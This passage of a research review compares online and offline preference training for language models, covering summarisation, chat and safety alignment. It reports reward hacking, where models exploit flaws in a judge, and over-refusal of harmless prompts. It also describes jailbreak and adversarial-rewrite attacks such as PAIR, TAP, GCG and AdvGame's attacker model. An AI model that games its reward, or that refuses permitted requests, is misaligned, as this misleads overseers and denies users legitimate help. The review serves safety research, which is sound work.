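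The theorem assumes log-linear models that can represent the ideal policy and judgements that follow the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that an inaccurate judge would lead the model to the judge's preferences instead. They also show in theory that collecting half the data from a carefully designed, fixed mix of prompts and answers can remove the dependence on starting coverage and reach a good solution in two rounds. Developers can prepare that half before training, so some of the benefit of online data comes from its variety and is available offline.

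In an experiment on Reddit summaries, the SFT model generated a first batch of pairs, and a reward model labelled them. The offline run trained on that batch for five passes, while the online run generated and labelled a new batch before each of its five passes. Over five repetitions, online DPO kept improving, whereas offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. Both runs used the same loss, judge and source for the first batch, so this is a cleaner comparison than one between a new model's answers and an old public dataset.

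### Separating answers, judgements and losses

"Online" can refer to three changes at once: fresh answers, fresh judgements and a different loss. Another experiment by Kim and colleagues helps to estimate the effect of the loss. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the judge. Preference distillation replaces DPO's definite labels with the probabilities implied by the reward model, and REBEL fits the change in an answer pair's log-ratio to the difference between its two reward scores. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%:

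| Loss | Fixed data | Online, round 1 | Online, round 2 | Online, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% |

The "fixed data" column shows results after three passes, or five for REBEL. The choice of loss made a difference of more than 7 points on fixed data, but less than 2 after three online rounds. DPO on fixed data achieved about 70% of online DPO's gain and beat online DPO's first round. The table has no error bars, so small differences may be due to chance, but nothing in it suggests that online training works because of a special loss. Swamy and colleagues' results agree, since they found a gap between online and offline training when both used the DPO loss.

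The effect of fresh answers without fresh judgements is harder to isolate. HyPO comes closest, because it uses fresh samples only for the KL penalty, and it gained 4 to 6 points on the Reddit summaries. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO, which used a reward model to rank the samples, gained about 6 on the same task. The two gains are not directly comparable because the baselines, judges and training settings differed, but a substantial part of the advantage evidently does not require ranking the new answers.

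A multilingual study isolates the source of the answers in a different way. In Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, the main experiment trains EuroLLM-9B with offline DPO on its own answers to 20,000 prompts in each of seven European languages. The model writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is the answer closest to two standard deviations below the mean. The comparison run follows the same procedure with answers from another model, aya-3B. These are the changes in average benchmark score when the model trained on all languages together:

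| Language | Own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but the table supports a weaker claim. The model's own answers were better in five languages, by less than a point in each, and worse in Danish and Italian, with averages of +0.4 against +0.2. Training on Italian alone gave a much bigger difference, +3.6 against −0.5, but this is hard to rely on because it reversed in the joint run. The test also changes the quality of the answers along with their source, because aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B.

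These experiments all judge each round's answers with reward models that stay fixed throughout, so none of them measures the value of new human judgements on those answers. The coverage-improvement theorem suggests that accurate new judgements could add much more, but they are also the most expensive part of online training, because people would have to compare answers after every update.

### Training against an imperfect judge

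Online training gives the reward model's mistakes more chances to affect the result, because it keeps producing new answers to score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a flaw that the reward model wrongly gives a top score. In a set of 25 answers, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%, and a flawed answer then becomes the preferred one. If training on these answers raises the share with the flaw to 5%, the next round will have a flawed winner for 72% of prompts. An offline dataset built with the same reward model would contain the first round's mistakes, but their number would stay fixed during training.

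The judge may also become less reliable as training continues, because the model's answers grow less like those the judge was trained on. In Lin and colleagues' tests, explicit reward models lost about 10 points of ranking accuracy on new datasets. They still have an advantage over implicit rewards, but this drop means that improvement in the first few rounds is weak evidence that later rounds are safe.

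The choice of reference model can make the problem worse. REBEL measures each round's penalty from the previous round's model, so a small push in the same direction accumulates. With a constant β, its ideal solution after K rounds is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp( K × r(x, y) / β )

If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, a reward gap of β between two answers multiplies the odds of the better one over the worse one by 2.7 after one round and 148 after five. The ideal solution stays the same in every round if the original reference model is kept. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. Their modified version, which subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds have already built into the model, kept improving and reached 44.1%. REBEL's drop is small, but its timing is consistent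 with the reward's effect accumulating over rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also tried online DPO, but only on Danish. Offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's score by about 0.6 points and kept the gain, whereas the online run stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the model exploits the reward model's biases, though they call the result suggestive. The online run sampled only 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, so its preference pairs may have been less informative, and the researchers did not show directly that reward scores rose while quality fell.

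A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the original reference model, stopping when an independent judge finds no improvement, and collecting some new human comparisons of the current model's answers. The new comparisons matter most when the reward model makes consistent errors, because more labels from it would repeat them.

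## Offline and online methods compared on safety

Online training does somewhat better than offline training on summarisation and chat, but this advantage may not extend to safety. Safety comparisons often change the loss, the source of the answers, the judge and the prompts all at once, so interpreting them requires knowing what each experiment held fixed.

### PPO and DPO on the same kind of data

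In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. To put safety first, they preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%.

Iterative DPO did about as well as PPO. It uses the same loss as offline DPO but trains on fresh answers, so the gap between offline DPO and PPO seems to come mostly from the data. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrow coverage of fixed preference data. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that the comparisons did not cover. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers unlikely. The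 researchers also improved PPO with large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the trained one, which may explain part of its lead.

A newer evaluation found no such gap. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Every method started from the same SFT model and used the same mix of about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer complied with a harmful request. The table shows how often answers complied at a temperature of 1. Of the three test sets, only SafeRLHF comes from the same source as the safety training data.

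| Training | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| SFT, then PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

DPO was safer than PPO on two of the three sets and about equal on the third. ORPO looked acceptable on familiar prompts but gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the unfamiliar ones. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the imitation term in ORPO's loss caused this. That term cannot be the only cause of poor generalisation, because KTO lacks it and also got much worse on unfamiliar prompts.

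The choice of pairs may explain why DPO did much better here than in the 2024 study. Janiak and colleagues kept only safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, whereas the labelling rule in the 2024 study also allowed pairs of two safe or two unsafe answers. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two refusals can make models more compliant. However, the two comparisons of PPO and DPO also used different judges and test prompts, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

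The best-of-16 row shows the effect of using the reward model to select answers without training the policy. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model gave a harmful answer 91.3% of the time. If 16 attempts at a prompt failed independently at that rate, all of them would be harmful for only 23% of prompts, but the answer the reward model picked was harmful for 74%. Either the failures cluster on certain prompts, or the reward model often picked a harmful answer when a safe one was available. PPO used the same reward model to make many small updates to the policy and reached 2.0%, a far larger reduction than a single round of selection achieved.

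DPO did not repeat its strong result on Qwen2, the other model in the study. The DPO-trained Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 7% of the SafeRLHF prompts and 42% of the prompts in each of the other two sets, while the KTO-trained version's rates were 2%, 17% and 16%. The researchers did not train Qwen2 with PPO, so the evidence that offline DPO can match PPO on safety comes from one old model.

These tests also used plain harmful requests, with no adaptive attacks. False refusals were rare for every preference-trained model, but the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that gave the models little reason to refuse. DPO's refusals included a safe alternative more often than PPO's, though DPO's answers to ordinary requests tended to be too long.

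### Pairs written by stronger models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, used offline DPO throughout and changed only the preference pairs. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then with DPO on pairs built from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. In some datasets, an answer from GPT-4o or a larger open model was always the preferred answer, and the trained model's own answer was the rejected one. In others, the pairs were the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest, drawn either from a pool of 11 models or from the trained model alone.

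GPT-4o then rated each model's answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | GPT-4o over own answer | Larger model over own answer | Best over worst, 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | Best over worst, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 47% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
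| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 50% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 33% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 62% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 66% | 69% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 68% | 39% | 41% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 55% | 22% | 26% | 14% |

Every model was safest after training on its own answers and least safe when a stronger model supplied the preferred answers. When the strategies were applied to general prompts, the choice between them made little difference to scores on five general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the safety problem.

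Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns a shortcut, telling the answers apart by their style. GPT-4o and a 7B model write so differently that a simple linear classifier could separate their answers almost perfectly. The DPO loss on these pairs fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps, whereas it declined slowly on the model's own answers. Such a shortcut would be harmful because DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin. Once style alone separates the two answers, the model learns almost nothing more from the pair, even if it has not learned to refuse.

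Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the two answers were moderately easy to separate. Nearly identical answers may provide no useful information about safety. The researchers also tried to identify the shortcut, using Llama 2 and pairs in which the dataset's preferred answer was ranked above the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% without correction, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts and 53% when both answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these features accounts for the damage, so the shortcut that models supposedly exploit is still unknown.

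The labelling rule is another possible explanation. If a stronger model's answer is always labelled as preferred, the trained model's own answer is always rejected, even when it is a good refusal. After SFT on 50,000 safety examples, many of its answers probably were refusals, so DPO would have directly lowered their probability. The averages in the table are consistent with this. Using a reward model to choose from the pool of 11 models cut attack success from 54% to 22%, and restricting the pool to the model's own answers cut it by a further 8 points. The first change also altered the source of the rejected answers, so these figures separate the two effects only approximately, but using other models' answers appears to harm safety much less when a reward model compares them.

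The remaining 8 points are fairly credible because the difference has the same sign for all six models, although with 100 prompts each, some of the individual differences are too small to trust. The cut-off at a rating of 5 does not explain the difference, since GPT-4o's average ratings are also better for the models trained on their own answers. Counting refusal phrases would not have shown this advantage, because models trained on the pool used them at least as often. Some models trained on their own answers therefore evidently avoided harm without a stock refusal.

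These results seem to conflict with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, which also used the models' own answers. But in that experiment each model wrote only two answers per prompt, and picking the best and worst of several is more likely to produce a pair that differs in safety. A model's own answers may therefore help only when some are safer than others.

Wang and colleagues call AdvBench a jailbreak test, but its requests are plainly worded, so the scores may mostly reflect ordinary refusals. The evaluation does not measure over-refusal. Every run used a dataset fixed in advance, so the study shows the value of on-policy answers at the start of training but does not test whether refreshing them during training helps.

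### AdvGame: training an attacker and a defender together

AdvGame refreshes the prompts as well as the answers. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train one language model to attack and another to defend, both with online DPO. Training starts from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, and each step works as follows:

1. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways. It tries to make a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful.
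2. A judge model rejects any version that no longer asks for the same thing.
3. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version, without seeing the original request.
4. The judge picks the better answer. For a harmless request, this is the one that complies more fully. For a harmful request, it is the one that better deflects, for example by offering safe information on a related subject.
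5. The judge compares the winning answers to the two versions, now using the opposite criterion, to decide which version was the better attack.
6. Both models take a training step on the resulting pairs.

Both models use the standard DPO loss. The defender's loss compares its two answers to a prompt, and the attacker's loss compares its two versions of a request.

An earlier method, Self-RedTeam (2025), uses the same weights for attacker and defender and trains them with GRPO on scores from a judge. It treats the game as zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write good attacks is unsafe as a defender. They also argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. In AdvGame, the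 attacker must instead draw out a compliant answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one.

The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the Llama attacker, they used a version with its refusals removed because the standard model would not write attacks. Each run used 16 H200 processors for at most 48 hours, and much of that time was spent generating text for two models.

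### Results under fixed and adaptive attacks

For the adaptive tests, the researchers reran three standard attacks on each trained model. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the prompts, while GCG searches for a suffix to add to them. The first six rows of the table give attack success rates, where lower is better. The last two rows give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered, where higher is better.

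| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, before | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (fixed) | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak (fixed) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" (fixed) | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR (adaptive) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
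| TAP (adaptive) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG (adaptive) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless, jailbreak-like | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

AdvGame greatly reduced the success of attacks written in natural language, including adaptive ones, but nobody designed an attack specifically against it. It was no better than Self-RedTeam against suffix attacks, about a quarter of which still succeeded. Paulus and colleagues focus on readable attacks and expect other filters to catch suffixes, which usually look like random text.

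Ordinary users wrote and shared "Do Anything Now" prompts to get chatbots to break their rules, and these prompts still worked on Llama 42% of the time. An attacker model learns to defeat the current defender, and it may never produce a style of attack that people already use.

How much compliance falls depends heavily on the model and the test. Qwen stopped answering about 6% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Llama had answered nearly all of these prompts but now refused 30%, even though it answered slightly more of the XSTest prompts than before. XSTest checks for reactions to alarming words, so a model can do well on it and still refuse requests with a suspicious structure. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to a weaker attacker that produced too few convincing harmless prompts in the jailbreak style. Compliance fell almost as much in Self-RedTeam's Llama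 model, which fits that explanation.

AdvGame training mostly preserved general ability. On Arena-Hard, Qwen's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama's from 33.6 to 41.0, perhaps because half of the game rewards full answers to harmless requests. Self-RedTeam reduced Llama's score to 13.6, but the AdvGame researchers trained that version themselves, and Self-RedTeam's developers might have obtained a better result.

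The study did not include offline DPO trained on the same requests, so the improvement over the starting model does not measure the benefit of online training. The closest comparison is with representation rerouting, which is offline but not a preference method. On the Llama models, rerouting had a HarmBench attack success rate of 7.3%, almost the same as AdvGame's 7.4%, and a rate of 1.0% on "Do Anything Now" prompts, far below AdvGame's 42.0%. AdvGame answered 69.9% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts and scored 41.0 on Arena-Hard, while the rerouted model answered 48.4% and scored 22.1. By these measures, AdvGame's advantage was that it made the model safer with less loss of usefulness. The rerouted model started from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, which may account for some of the difference, and the comparison does not include adaptive attacks.

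### The loss, the sampling and the attacker

Paulus and colleagues also changed parts of AdvGame one at a time, using Qwen. In most runs, a running average of the model's weights generated the prompts and answers instead of the current model. The judge either saw two answers side by side or scored each one separately. These are attack success rates on the fixed tests:

| Loss | Judge | Model that writes the text | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
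|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Side by side | Averaged | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| IPO | Side by side | Averaged | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| DPO, attacker not trained to attack | Side by side | Averaged | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO | Separate scores | Averaged | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO | Side by side | Current | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | Separate scores | Current | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
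| GRPO | Separate scores | Averaged | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

The main DPO run clearly beat both GRPO runs, but it used a different judge. When both methods used separate scores, they were about equal on HarmBench, and each did better on one of the other two tests. DPO and IPO also performed about equally well under the same conditions. The choice of loss therefore matters less than the first comparison suggests, although it affects which other settings work, since DPO did much better with text from the averaged model and GRPO with text from the current one.

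Data sampled from the averaged model is still on-policy as defined here, because that model is a recent copy of the one being trained, so the benefit of averaging is not evidence against on-policy data. Paulus and colleagues suggest that sampling from the current model lets training overreact to its latest changes. But AdvGame also uses the averaged model as its final model, so some of the improvement may come from averaging the weights rather than from the text the averaged model generated.

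The amount of averaging is also unclear. The published update is

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current model

with γ = 0.95. Taken literally, this gives the current model 95% of the weight, so the average barely lags behind it. The researchers call γ a decay rate, which normally means that the old average keeps 95%, and in that case an update takes about 14 steps to lose half its influence. Such a large effect on attack success is easier to understand with the slower average.

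Training the attacker beyond the required output format lowered the defender's HarmBench score only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.7%. It helped more on the other two tests, with WildJailbreak falling from 16.6% to 8.5%. The attacker that had learned only the format still rewrote requests, so most of the defender's improvement over the original model came from training on rewritten requests. A developer could produce many rewrites in advance and train on them offline, but the experiment does not show how well that would work, because the defender generated fresh answers in every run.

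The form of the game seems to matter more than it appears to from the table. AdvGame with GRPO differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in having a separate attacker and a game that is not zero-sum. On Qwen, the two were close on HarmBench, a fixed test, at 14.9% and 16.8%, but further apart under PAIR, TAP and suffix search. Attack success under PAIR was 15.0% for AdvGame with GRPO and 37.2% for Self-RedTeam, and under TAP it was 18.1% and 40.3%. Suffix search reversed the order, with 32.9% for AdvGame with GRPO and 23.4% for Self-RedTeam.

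None of these runs isolates the effect of fresh answers. *More is Less* provides better evidence about the source of the answers, but only for datasets collected before training. The 2024 comparison on SafeRLHF suggests that refreshing answers can help a great deal, since iterative DPO caught up with PPO. However, that comparison did not include adaptive attackers.

### Reward hacking in online safety training

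Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models exploited their judge when it scored answers separately. In that run, the judge's scores on validation prompts looked better than in the main run, yet attack success on HarmBench was three times as high. As the researchers acknowledge, the judges in the two runs had different instructions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The HarmBench results show a worse defender, but noisier labels could have caused this even if the model had not exploited any particular flaw in the judge.

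One argument for comparing answers side by side is that a judge's scores depend on context, so an 8 for an answer about chemistry may not equal an 8 for one about fraud. This only weakly explains the defender's results, because DPO and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, and a judge that is generous about one subject favours neither answer. The argument applies better to the attacker, whose two versions of a request may look very different. Seeing both answers may also help the judge notice small differences that it would miss when scoring each answer separately from 0 to 10.

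The size of the judge may matter too. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave higher rewards during training than one with 32 billion, which Paulus and colleagues read as a possible sign that the defender had learned to exploit the smaller judge. The smaller judge could also have been more lenient, so the higher rewards don't prove exploitation.

Over-refusal is a more concrete danger. When Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO, false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence from the reference model exceeded about 6, so they chose a stronger penalty to stay below that level. The false refusals occurred even on ordinary instructions. This pattern resembles the usual over-optimisation curve, with excessive caution as the visible failure.

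Attack success alone can mislead a developer choosing between runs, as AdvGame's results on Llama show. GRPO reduced attack success to 1.7% on HarmBench and 9.4% under suffix search, while DPO reduced it to 7.4% and 24.4%. But the GRPO model answered only 45.6% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts, compared with 69.9% for the DPO model and 98.8% before training.
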